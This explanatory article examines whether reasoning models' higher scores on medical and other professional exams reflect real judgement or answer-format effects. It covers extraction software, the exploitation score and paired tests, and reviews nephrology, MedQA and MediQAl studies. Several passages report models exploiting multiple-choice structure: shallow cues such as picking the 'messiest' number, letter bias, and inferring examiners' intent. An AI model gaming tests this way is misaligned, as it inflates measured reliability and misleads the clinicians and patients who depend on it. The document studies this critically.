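# Does inference-time reasoning make language models more reliable on high-stakes professional questions? Separating reasoning gains from answer-format effects

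## Inference-time reasoning and how professional questions are scored

Inference-time reasoning is the computation a language model spends on a question before it gives an answer. The model usually works through the problem in writing, sometimes for thousands of words, and states its answer at the end. The approach spread after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, and models of this kind now score higher on medical, legal and financial examinations than models that answer at once. People also ask them questions where a mistake can hurt someone, such as whether two drugs are safe together. The higher scores may reflect better professional judgement, but they may also come partly from how the questions are posed and marked. Understanding how that could happen requires knowing how a model produces its reasoning and how a program turns the result into a score.

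### How a model writes and reasons

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs. In the first stage of training, the model practices this prediction on huge amounts of text. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's command of language and broad knowledge of the world to that stage.

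A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to reply with a single letter can do very little computation to work out its answer. If it writes some steps first, the later tokens can draw on them, and the model can use a partial result from line two on line ten. These written steps are called the chain of thought. Early on, researchers got models to write them by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the question. The steps may not accurately record the computation that produced the answer.

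A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought before each answer because its training rewarded it for chains that ended well. The best-documented recipe comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its simplest version the model wrote 16 attempts at each training question. A program gave an attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

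$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the tags in place. Each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, the question teaches nothing. Nobody grades the steps themselves. (The released R1 model went through further stages, which used examples of readable reasoning and learned judgements of helpfulness.)

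This training method needs answers that a machine can check, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason the method became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its data because their correctness is hard to determine. It included about 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, and the reward for these depended only on whether the model chose the right option. Few of these questions concerned medicine, but they mean that at least one major reasoning model was trained partly by rewarding it for picking the option marked correct, which is also how examiners later tested it. This makes it worth testing whether such models learn tricks for handling options, though it doesn't show that they do.

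### One longer chain, or several answers and a vote

A language model's answers can be improved after training. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines test-time scaling as using more computation when a model answers, without training it further. The two main methods are sequential and parallel scaling.

Sequential computation makes one chain of reasoning longer. The usual control is the token budget, the maximum length of text a model may generate on a question, including its reasoning. The model can stop before reaching that limit. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunter method, budget forcing, which can also impose a minimum. Whenever the model is about to stop reasoning too soon, software suppresses the stop marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues and may revise its reasoning. To impose a maximum, the software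 inserts the stop marker, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. The weakness of a single chain is that a model that misreads the case early on can recover only by correcting itself later in the same chain.

Parallel computation runs the model several times on the same question and combines the finished answers, most simply by a majority vote. For one of their baselines, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models*, sampled 64 answers per question and kept the most frequent. Some versions weight the vote: *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (2026), a medical evaluation, divided the number of votes for each answer by the logarithm of the average length of the responses that gave it, which favours answers reached in shorter responses. Voting works when a program can recognise which answers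 are the same, as it can with letters or numbers. Longer answers, such as five paragraphs of advice to a patient, need a further judge to decide which of them agree.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, add a third family, in which software scores unfinished chains and extends only the promising ones. They also point out that a benchmark always scores a model together with the rest of its set-up, including the prompt, sampling settings, budget, voting rule and the program that extracts the answer, so changing any of these can change the model's measured accuracy.

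### One question from prompt to score

Here is an invented question in the style of a medical licensing exam. The description of the case is called the stem. INR measures how slowly blood clots, and this patient's should be between 2 and 3.

> A 71-year-old woman takes the blood thinner warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Five days ago she began trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a urinary tract infection. She now has bleeding gums and new bruises on both arms. Her INR is 6.8; a month ago it was 2.4. Which of the following best explains the change? (A) More leafy green vegetables in her diet. (B) Destruction of platelets by her immune system. (C) Slower breakdown of warfarin because of the antibiotic. (D) Several missed doses of warfarin.

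The tester sends the model this text and tells it to reason first, then give the final letter in a fixed format, such as inside a box. A reasoning model might write that an INR of 6.8 means too much warfarin effect. It might then write that missed doses and the vitamin K in leafy vegetables would both lower the INR, and that platelet loss causes bruising but doesn't change the INR. That leaves sulfamethoxazole, which blocks the liver enzyme that clears warfarin, so the model answers C.

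A second program then looks for the letter, a step called answer extraction. In early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that their software was marking correct choices as wrong because the model had ignored the requested format. Their replacement looks, in order, for a bare letter, a letter in front of the option's text, a letter near a phrase like "the answer is", a letter near the end of the output without a "not" negating it, and the wording of the option itself. It still marks a response wrong if the response names the right answer only in the middle of a paragraph, or gives the wrong letter followed by the right text. When the token budget runs out before any letter appears, the tester must either count the question as wrong or force the model to answer at that point.

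The final step compares the extracted letter with the answer key. Here both are C, so the model gets one point regardless of its reasoning. Its accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of questions. In this example, the model could also have reached C by elimination, without knowing about the drug interaction, since the other three options can't explain a raised INR. Students do this too, and it is a real skill, but it only works when the question comes with options.

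### The same case as a short answer and as advice

Without the options, the question becomes "What explains the change?" and the model must supply the cause itself, which is called a free-text answer. If it writes "a drug interaction with her antibiotic" and the reference answer is "sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, the enzyme that breaks down warfarin", a program that compares strings will find almost no overlap. A clinician would probably accept the answer, but a strict examiner might want the mechanism.

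Human markers can settle such cases, but they are expensive, so most large tests use a model grader, a second language model that judges whether the answer matches the reference. One of the grading prompts Warner and colleagues wrote requires four separate verdicts: whether the core claim is right, whether the necessary details are there, whether the answer adds claims that could change the assessment, and whether it contains a critical error. The short answer above would likely pass on the core claim and fail on the details, so its mark depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. Model graders also have faults. Hariri and colleagues cite earlier work on graders that favoured longer answers, or answers in a particular position.

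The patient might instead write in herself, saying that she takes warfarin, started an antibiotic on Monday, and now bleeds from her gums when she brushes her teeth, and asking whether this is normal. Nobody has measured her INR yet. A good reply tells her to get medical help the same day for a blood test, to ask about her next warfarin dose before taking it, and to go to an emergency department if she hits her head or passes black stools. The enzyme behind the interaction hardly matters to this reply. HealthBench, one of the sets in the Medmarks suite, scores conversations like this against lists of criteria that physicians wrote. A reply that explained the interaction perfectly but didn't mention urgency would do badly here, even though the same knowledge would have earned full marks on a multiple-choice question.

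### The main medical question sets

Six sets recur throughout the research on medical questions.

- MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, holds questions from medical board exams and mock tests, 12,723 of them in English. Some ask for a single fact, others describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step. Its makers deleted one wrong option at random from each US question to leave four; some later studies use a five-option version.
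- MedMCQA has about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests. The questions that Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) collected in *MedMCQA* are short, about 13 tokens on average.
- PubMedQA, from Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, gives the model a research abstract without its conclusion and asks whether the answer to the study's question is yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of the items.
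- MedXpertQA offers ten options on its text questions and five on those with images, 4,460 questions in all, drawn largely from US licensing and specialty-board material. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, discarded questions that existing models answered too easily and used language models to write extra wrong options, which physicians then reviewed. Low scores on it are partly by design.
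- MedCalc-Bench has no options. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, paired 1,047 patient notes with 55 clinical calculators; most formula results count as right within 5%, while point scores and dates must match exactly. An audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), found more than 20 errors in the official calculators and describes the set as mainly a test of formula recall and arithmetic.
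- The health part of MMLU-Pro, a general test across many academic subjects, asks about health topics with up to ten options. The version in Medmarks has 823 questions.

Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option question set, 33% on PubMedQA, 10% on the text half of MedXpertQA and almost 0% on MedCalc-Bench, so a model that gets the same score on two of these sets has not beaten guessing by the same margin.

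The sets also mostly don't test reasoning. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to separate questions that need several steps of inference from questions that need a remembered fact, and applied it to 11 biomedical benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. It put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. The distinction isn't always clear (a medical expert matched the reference labels on 79% of a test sample, the classifier on 81%), but the rough proportion seems believable. Some questions are also faulty. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph or heart tracing, and a MedMCQA question whose four options read "A", "B", "C" and "D", which a model could get right only by guessing or by having seen it before.

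### Why exams, and what accuracy leaves out

Exams became the usual test largely because they already existed. Professional bodies had written thousands of questions with agreed answers, and a program can mark them all in moments for almost nothing. A model's score can also be compared with the regulator's pass mark and with records of how people do. Pal and colleagues, for example, report that the strongest candidates in the Indian exams average about 90%. Exam results are also easy to explain, since anybody can understand what it means to pass a licensing exam.

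It is also a little misleading. Human doctors must pass other checks, including years of supervised work with patients, so the exam only has to catch what those checks miss. A model that passes has only passed the exam. Ren and colleagues stress that clinical work is also very different from an exam, because clinicians decide on incomplete evidence that keeps changing, while an exam question gives a fixed set of facts that have already been selected.

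Accuracy is an average, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Reliability is broader, because a reliable model is right consistently across repeated runs, rewordings and answer formats, and signals when an answer may be wrong. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. If both score 90% on 100 questions, the first might miss the same ten questions on every run, while the second has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. Over five runs, the first gets 90 questions right every time and the second only about 59, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A majority vote over those runs raises the second model's accuracy to about 99% but doesn't improve the first's, and the first model's five identical wrong answers will look like confidence. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show where.

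An exam also counts every wrong answer the same. In the warfarin question, B and D both score zero, but a doctor who believed B would order more blood tests and probably find the real problem, while one who believed D might tell a bleeding patient to catch up on her missed tablets. If a model answers 1,000 such questions at 95% accuracy, 50 patients get a wrong answer. The harm depends on which wrong answers they get and whether anything warned them or their doctors to check. The warning could be a stated confidence low enough to prompt a second look, or a refusal to answer without more information. Most of these exams give a refusal the same score as a dangerous mistake and a lucky guess a higher one.

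## What a higher score can consist of, and the experiment that separates the parts

Suppose a model scores 70% on a multiple-choice licensing exam when it answers at once and 85% when it reasons first. More of its choices match the answer key, but that can happen in several ways, and some of them don't help a patient or client whose question comes without answer options.

### Six routes to the right letter

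The question about the woman on warfarin leaves room for all of these.

- The model can solve the problem, by reasoning from the high INR to the only recent change the case mentions, the antibiotic.
- It can recall more. A model that has just written "sulfamethoxazole" and "liver enzyme" in its chain of thought may produce a fact about the interaction that it would have missed in a one-letter reply.
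- It can eliminate options until only C remains.
- It can work backwards, by assuming each option in turn and checking it against the case. This is especially effective in calculations: if the model arrives at 35 mg and the options are 20, 40, 60 and 80, the mismatch reveals a slip.
- It can infer what the examiner wants. Exam writers rarely mention a new drug for no reason, and they sometimes give the answer away by making the correct option longer or more careful than the others.
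- It can produce an answer the software can read, for instance by ending with the letter in a box instead of burying it in a paragraph.

Solving and recalling would help just as much in a consultation as on the exam. Elimination and working backwards would help only partly, because doctors also rule out causes but have to think of them first, while the exam lists them as options. Guessing the examiner's intentions is useless with a real patient, who mentions irrelevant things and leaves out important ones. Putting the answer in a box doesn't help a person reading it.

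Researchers disagree about how harshly to judge the routes that use the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read 180 chains of thought from models that had seen the options of a school science test but not the questions. They found models recalling facts about the options, discarding false ones, noticing patterns among them, and guessing the hidden question. Some models also used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. The researchers argue that only the shallow cues defeat the purpose of the test, since students with partial knowledge use all the other strategies. That seems fair as a claim about knowledge, because a model that rejects an option on the grounds that spiders don't eat grass does know something about spiders. But that knowledge may not be enough to produce an answer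 without options.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally distinguish free-text answering from multiple choice. A question has a set of correct answers, which may include many wordings. A model answering in free text must produce a member of that set, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question only has to distinguish one member from several incorrect options. People sometimes want a model to choose between given options, for example when a doctor is deciding between two drugs, but this is uncommon. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, estimate that about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things the user supplies.

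### How much of the gain depends on the options

The obvious check is to ask the same questions without options, but the two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because a model that knows nothing still gets 25% when there are four options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, correct for this by crediting the free-text score with lucky guesses. Let $A_{MC}$ be accuracy with options, $A_{FT}$ accuracy without them, and $k$ the number of options. A model that guessed at random whenever it couldn't produce the answer itself would score $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$ on the multiple-choice version. The exploitation score $E$ is its accuracy beyond that:

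$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

An $E$ of 0.12 means that the model loses 12 correct answers in every 100 when the options are removed, after correcting for lucky guesses. Here is an invented example with four options.

| | With options | Without options | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 70% | 50% | 0.075 |
| Reasons first | 85% | 55% | 0.1875 |

In the first row, $E = 0.70 - 0.25 - 0.50 \times 0.75 = 0.075$. In the second, $E = 0.85 - 0.25 - 0.55 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. Reasoning raises free-text accuracy by five points, which accounts for only 3.75 points of the multiple-choice gain because guessing would already have earned the model a quarter of those five. The other 11.25 points are the rise in $E$, so they depend on the options. The exam score would rise by 15 points, but somebody who never supplies options would see a gain of five.

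Raman and colleagues found higher exploitation scores among reasoning models in general, but "exploitation" is too harsh a word for what the score measures. A model might be able to produce the answer to half the questions and, on the other half, rule out two of the four options because it knows they are wrong. It would score 75% with options and get an $E$ of 0.125 without any trickery.

$E$ also has a ceiling of $(1 - A_{FT})(k-1)/k$, because $A_{MC}$ can't exceed 100%. With four options, a model with 80% free-text accuracy can reach at most 0.15, while a model with 40% can reach 0.45. A strong model may therefore have a low $E$ only because the ceiling rules out a high one. Raman and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's o3, which got 77% in free text.

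$E$ can even be negative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what the characters in a story believe. When it removed the answer options, the reasoning models improved, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. With the options in view, the reasoning models had tended to look for ways to justify one of them instead of following the story.

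Finally, the $1/k$ assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge does no better than chance, which is true only if the correct letters are evenly spread or the model has no favourite letter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the options from a Ukrainian exam for judges without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time. The correct answer was A for 29% of those items, so the model scored 29% with little sign of having used the content. Putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the results corrects for this, because a model that chooses only by letter then scores exactly 25%.

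### Gains that come from the marking software

Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80% of questions, with or without reasoning. The scoring software can find an answer letter in 90% of its outputs when it answers immediately, and in 98% when it reasons first, because it then states its final choice more clearly. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, and the model is right equally often in readable and unreadable outputs, reasoning raises the score from $0.80 \times 0.90 = 72\%$ to $0.80 \times 0.98 = 78.4\%$ without improving the model's choices.

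Gaps in readability can be much larger than that. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching software failed to read 47.4% of a small Llama-3 model's answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.3% for the largest Gemma-3 model. Such gaps can change which model appears better. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but human markers ranked it below.

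Reasoning can also make outputs harder to read. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) attributes failures in a hand-checked sample to contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. Long chains of thought give a model more opportunity for each of these, and it may also use up the token budget before reaching an answer.

Researchers disagree about how to score unreadable outputs. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them when calculating accuracy, while *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong because following the requested format is partly a skill. The choice can reverse a result. Ovcharov raised the token budget of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from 2,048 to 4,096 on 400 items with the question hidden, and the share of unreadable replies fell from 18.0% to 1.5%. The published percentages imply that the number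 of correct answers rose from 83 to 91. If unreadable replies count as wrong, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 22.8%, but Ovcharov excluded them, so the reported accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.1%. Both changes are small enough to be noise.

Excluding unreadable replies is fair only if the model would have done equally well on those questions, and a model probably runs out of its token budget on the hard ones. Readers therefore need to see the share of unreadable replies alongside the score.

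### Answers fixed and answers broken

If reasoning raises accuracy on 100 questions from 70% to 85%, it may have corrected 15 wrong answers and left the rest unchanged, or it may have corrected 25 and made ten right answers wrong. The difference matters to a hospital that already uses the model without reasoning. In the second case, ten patients who would have had a correct answer now get a wrong one, possibly on the kinds of case where staff had come to trust the model.

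Some answers change between runs by chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, two runs with identical settings will differ on about ten of them, five in each direction. Comparing one run with reasoning to one run without it will therefore exaggerate both the number of answers that reasoning fixes and the number it breaks. With several runs of each kind, a tester can see how often the model gets each question right with and without reasoning, and distinguish questions that reasoning reliably breaks from those on which the model had an even chance either way.

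The same counts are enough for McNemar's significance test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If reasoning made no difference, each of these questions would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 0 would then be about 0.00006, and for 25 to 10 it would be about 0.017.

McNemar's test compares the two conditions question by question. This pairing helps because a hard question is usually hard in both conditions, and the comparison cancels that shared difficulty. In Ovcharov's data, an instruction to reason step by step raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 from 73.8% to 80.5% on 400 questions, this time with the question shown, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. If the two percentages had come from different sets of 400 questions, the p-value would have been about 0.02.

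### How many questions it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an exam as a random sample from all the questions that the examiners could have asked. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 68 questions at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4.85 points and the margin about 9.5, so the model's accuracy on the wider pool could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The margin on the difference between two such scores, from separate sets of 68 questions, is more than 13 points. Miller calculates that even a paired comparison needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, under assumptions that seem reasonable for this kind of test.

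Repeated runs also make smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise caused by a model's varying answers from the noise caused by which questions the test happens to include. On a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing alone reduced this to eight points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduced it to between two and four. But averaging only removes the noise in the answers, so running the same 68 questions more times would not show whether they happen to suit the model.

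Published margins of error are often too narrow. A model tends to get questions that share a passage right or wrong together, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Professional exams that ask several questions about one patient or one contract have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

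Measuring the rise in $E$ takes even more questions, because it compares two gains, each with its own error. In the earlier invented case, reasoning fixes 25 answers and breaks ten per 100. On 100 questions, this 15-point gain has a margin of about 11 points. If the free-text gain is equally noisy and its errors are independent, the 11.25-point rise in $E$ has a margin of about 14 points, so the true rise could be zero. On 1,000 questions, the margin for the rise falls to about 4.4 points. A small study can therefore show that reasoning raises exam scores without showing why.

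### The full experiment

The experiment that would separate the parts follows the layout of the table of invented figures. One model answers the same questions under four conditions, with reasoning on or off and with or without options. The tester selects beforehand only questions that make sense without their options, and shuffles the order of the options. In all four conditions the model also writes its answer in words, and a single grader marks these answers without knowing which condition they came from. If a program matched letters when there were options and a model graded free text when there were none, $E$ would include every quirk of the model grader. Each condition needs several runs, with a token budget large enough that the model nearly always finishes. Miller advises against lowering the randomness setting to get steadier results, because that changes how the model behaves.

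Most published studies cover part of this experiment. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical questions with and without options, graded the free-text answers with one fixed model, and ran McNemar's test on each model. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, which gives an average $E$ of about 0.19. They didn't switch reasoning off, so we can't tell from their figures how much of that $E$ comes from reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger switched reasoning on and off, but they hid the question rather than the options. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that changing from multiple choice to free text significantly altered the scores of medical reasoning models.

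Raman and colleagues tried another arrangement, in which the model reasons about the question before seeing the options, then picks a letter. The options can't influence its reasoning if it picks without reasoning further, but most reasoning models can't do that and go over the options anyway. The arrangement works properly only for models that don't reason by default, or whose reasoning the tester can turn off for the second step.

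Reasoning can be hard to turn off. Ovcharov found no way to do so in GPT-5.6, and where a switch exists, the model may still reason with it off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) disabled the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it still wrote out inferences in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the models they tested, this leftover reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and rarest on yes-or-no questions. Much stricter instructions made about 40% of open-ended responses contain only the answer, but accuracy dropped by about 15 points. Turning reasoning off therefore removes less of it in free text than in multiple choice. That would make reasoning look less useful in free text than it is, and so exaggerate the rise in $E$.

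When reasoning is turned on, its amount also differs between formats. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models used roughly 2,200 tokens per question with options and 700 without, counting the prompt. Chandak and colleagues saw the same tendency and suggest that models first solve the problem as if there were no options, then go through the options if their answer doesn't match any. Removing the options therefore also removes some reasoning, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. A tester can record the lengths and compare answers of similar length, but can't easily make the lengths equal.

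### What the four conditions leave open

Some multiple-choice questions have a single correct answer only when the options are shown. Without them, "Which of the following is a side effect of amiodarone?" (a heart drug) has many correct answers, including thyroid disease and lung damage. If the answer key lists "deposits in the cornea", a model that writes "thyroid disease" is marked wrong even though the drug can cause it. The options would have shown which side effect the examiner had in mind, and using them for that is legitimate.

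Many multiple-choice questions can't be answered without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single answer, they lost more than half of their two test sets. Raman and colleagues used a cruder filter, based on phrases such as "which of the following", and kept 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no such filter, and many of their questions are very short ones from MedMCQA, so some of their 31-point drop probably comes from questions that nobody could have answered as posed.

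Filtering also biases the sample towards questions with one short, definite answer, and in Chandak and colleagues' study it shifted the sample towards science and engineering. It is likely to remove questions about the best next step for a patient, where several answers are defensible, even though these resemble professional work more closely than questions about enzymes do.

Marking free-text answers also introduces errors. Model graders agree closely with human markers when they have a reference answer and the question has only one, but even small error rates matter. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a true free-text accuracy of 55% appears as 50.4%, which adds about 3.5 points to $E$. The same error rate in every condition shrinks the measured gain from reasoning only slightly. But if the grader is more lenient towards the confident, detailed answers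 that a model writes after reasoning, it will create a false gain. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model can get wrong answers accepted by being vague or giving several answers at once.

Even without the options, a model may be able to answer a question from memory if it saw the question and answer during training. As a rough test of familiarity, Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct each question from its options alone. The models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't, by 7.4 points when they answered with the options and 14.5 points when they answered without them. This doesn't prove memorisation, because some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. But a free-text gain could still come from reasoning that helps a model recall an answer it saw in training, and ruling that out requires questions written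 after the model's training ended.

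## Exam scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models in medicine, law and finance

Most published comparisons give the same exam to a reasoning model and to a model that answers without long reasoning, rather than switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The scores often differ by 10 to 20 points, and the difference could have several causes. Identifying which question types and answer formats have the largest gaps can help narrow down these causes.

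### A renewal exam for kidney specialists

Kidney specialists in Japan can earn credit towards renewing their board certification by scoring at least 60% on an annual set of multiple-choice questions. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (Kitano, Masaki and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models and two Google models in Japanese on 209 of these questions from 2014 to 2023. All four models scored high enough to earn the credit. OpenAI's reasoning model, GPT-5, scored 87.6%, compared with 69.9% for GPT-4o. Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.7%, compared with 62.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

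GPT-5 got 44 questions right that GPT-4o missed, and missed seven that GPT-4o got right. For Google's reasoning and non-reasoning models, the numbers were 51 and seven. The seven questions that GPT-5 lost were about 5% of those GPT-4o had answered correctly. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once. There was no question that both reasoning models missed and both non-reasoning models got right.

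The study classifies each question as either general or clinical (about a patient), and separately as recall, interpretation or problem-solving.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gain in points | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (111) | 73.9% | 88.3% | 14 | 64.0% | 85.6% | 22 |
| Clinical (98) | 65.3% | 86.7% | 21 | 61.2% | 81.6% | 20 |
| Recall (108) | 73.1% | 88.9% | 16 | 62.0% | 86.1% | 24 |
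| Interpretation (56) | 66.1% | 82.1% | 16 | 60.7% | 76.8% | 16 |
| Problem-solving (45) | 66.7% | 91.1% | 24 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 20 |

If reasoning mainly improved inference, the gains should be largest on clinical and problem-solving questions and smallest on recall. OpenAI's models roughly fit this. After adjusting for the other features of each question, Kitano and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's odds of a right answer were 13.9 times GPT-4o's on clinical questions and 5.0 times on general ones, a significant difference. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these ratios look more dramatic than the percentages.)

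Google's models don't follow this pattern. Their largest gain was on recall, and their gain on interpretation was significantly smaller. Perhaps a chain of thought helps a model retrieve facts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also belongs to Google's more powerful line of models and Flash to its cheaper one, so Pro may know more medicine. The subgroups are also small, with each of the 45 problem-solving questions worth 2.2 percentage points. The two researchers who sorted the questions didn't measure how often they disagreed.

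All four models missed the same 15 questions, many of which depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics. In one, the models counted obesity as a major risk factor for patients with high blood pressure, as international standards do, but the 2019 Japanese guideline doesn't use it to assign patients to risk levels. More reasoning probably wouldn't help here if a model hasn't learned that the Japanese rule is different.

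### Questions that need reasoning and questions that don't

The same comparison is possible on a much larger pool, the 11 biomedical benchmarks that Thapa and colleagues sorted with their classifier. Only 32.8% of the questions overall needed complex reasoning, but the share varies enormously between sets:

| Question set | Questions | Share that needs complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 68.3% |
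| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |

MedMCQA supplied a third of the 12,609 questions. Without it, the share of recall questions would be about 45% instead of two-thirds, so that overall figure doesn't apply to medical exams in general. A high score on MedMCQA is weak evidence of reasoning, though a high score on MedQA might be fairly strong evidence.

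The classifier also partly measures question length. Thapa and colleagues found that a rule based only on word count agreed with the expert labels 72% of the time, compared with 81% for the classifier. Long questions usually describe a patient and usually need more inference, but they can have obvious answers. For example, the classifier mislabeled a question that described a woman with diabetes in detail but only required naming the test that screens for kidney damage.

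On this pool, the reasoning model's advantage was larger on the reasoning questions, as one would hope. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini got 68.9% of them right and GPT-4o got 58.5%, a gap of more than ten points. On the knowledge questions the gap was four points, with o4-mini at 77.0% and GPT-4o at 73.0%. The reasoning questions make up only a third of the pool but account for a little over half of o4-mini's overall lead. Since o4-mini is a small model, it seems unlikely that its lead came from having memorised more medicine, although its training was newer.

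O4-mini was also less affected than GPT-4o by a wrong suggestion. Thapa and colleagues started each model's reply with a wrong answer and a remark that it might be mistaken, then let the model continue. GPT-4o's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 58.5% to 55.0%, while o4-mini's barely changed, from 68.9% to 69.2%. This resistance would be useful when a doctor includes a mistaken first guess in the question.

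However, the gains aren't always larger on reasoning questions. When Thapa and colleagues prompted a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to think step by step, it gained 8.5 points on knowledge questions and only 4.7 on reasoning questions. Together with the Google result on the kidney exam, this suggests that writing out steps can also help a model recall facts, so the gain on "reasoning" questions isn't a measure of the gain from reasoning.

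### One French exam in three formats

All of these questions came with options. Bazoge (2026), in *MediQAl*, compared models on questions with and without them. The set contains 32,603 questions that professors and students had shared online as practice for the French national medical exams, which determine where graduates train and in which specialty. There are three formats:

- 17,017 questions have five options and one correct answer.
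- 10,617 have five options and at least two correct answers.
- 4,969 are open questions, for which the model writes a short answer without seeing any options.

GPT-4o labelled every question as testing either reasoning or understanding, which mostly means factual knowledge. A manual review of 858 labels found that 8.4% were wrong. Bazoge then tested seven reasoning models and a larger group of non-reasoning models, and calculated how much worse each did on reasoning questions than on understanding questions.

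When questions had a single correct option, non-reasoning models scored an average of 5.49 points lower on reasoning questions, while reasoning models scored only 2.15 points lower. The gaps were similar when several options were correct, at 5.55 and 2.02 points. But on open questions, the gap was nearly the same for both groups, at 7.79 points for non-reasoning models and 7.29 for reasoning models.

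The averages are weak evidence that reasoning models overcome their weakness on difficult cases only when they can see the options, because they give every model equal weight, including several that did very badly on this exam. On single-answer questions, where guessing scores about 19%, three of the seven reasoning models scored between 3.8% and 12.6%. A model that gets 4% of the factual questions right has almost no room to do worse on the others, so its small shortfall is not evidence about its reasoning. Many of these failures were also due to a token limit. Bazoge gave the openly available reasoning models a budget of 8,192 tokens, and a manual check found them still reasoning when it ran out.

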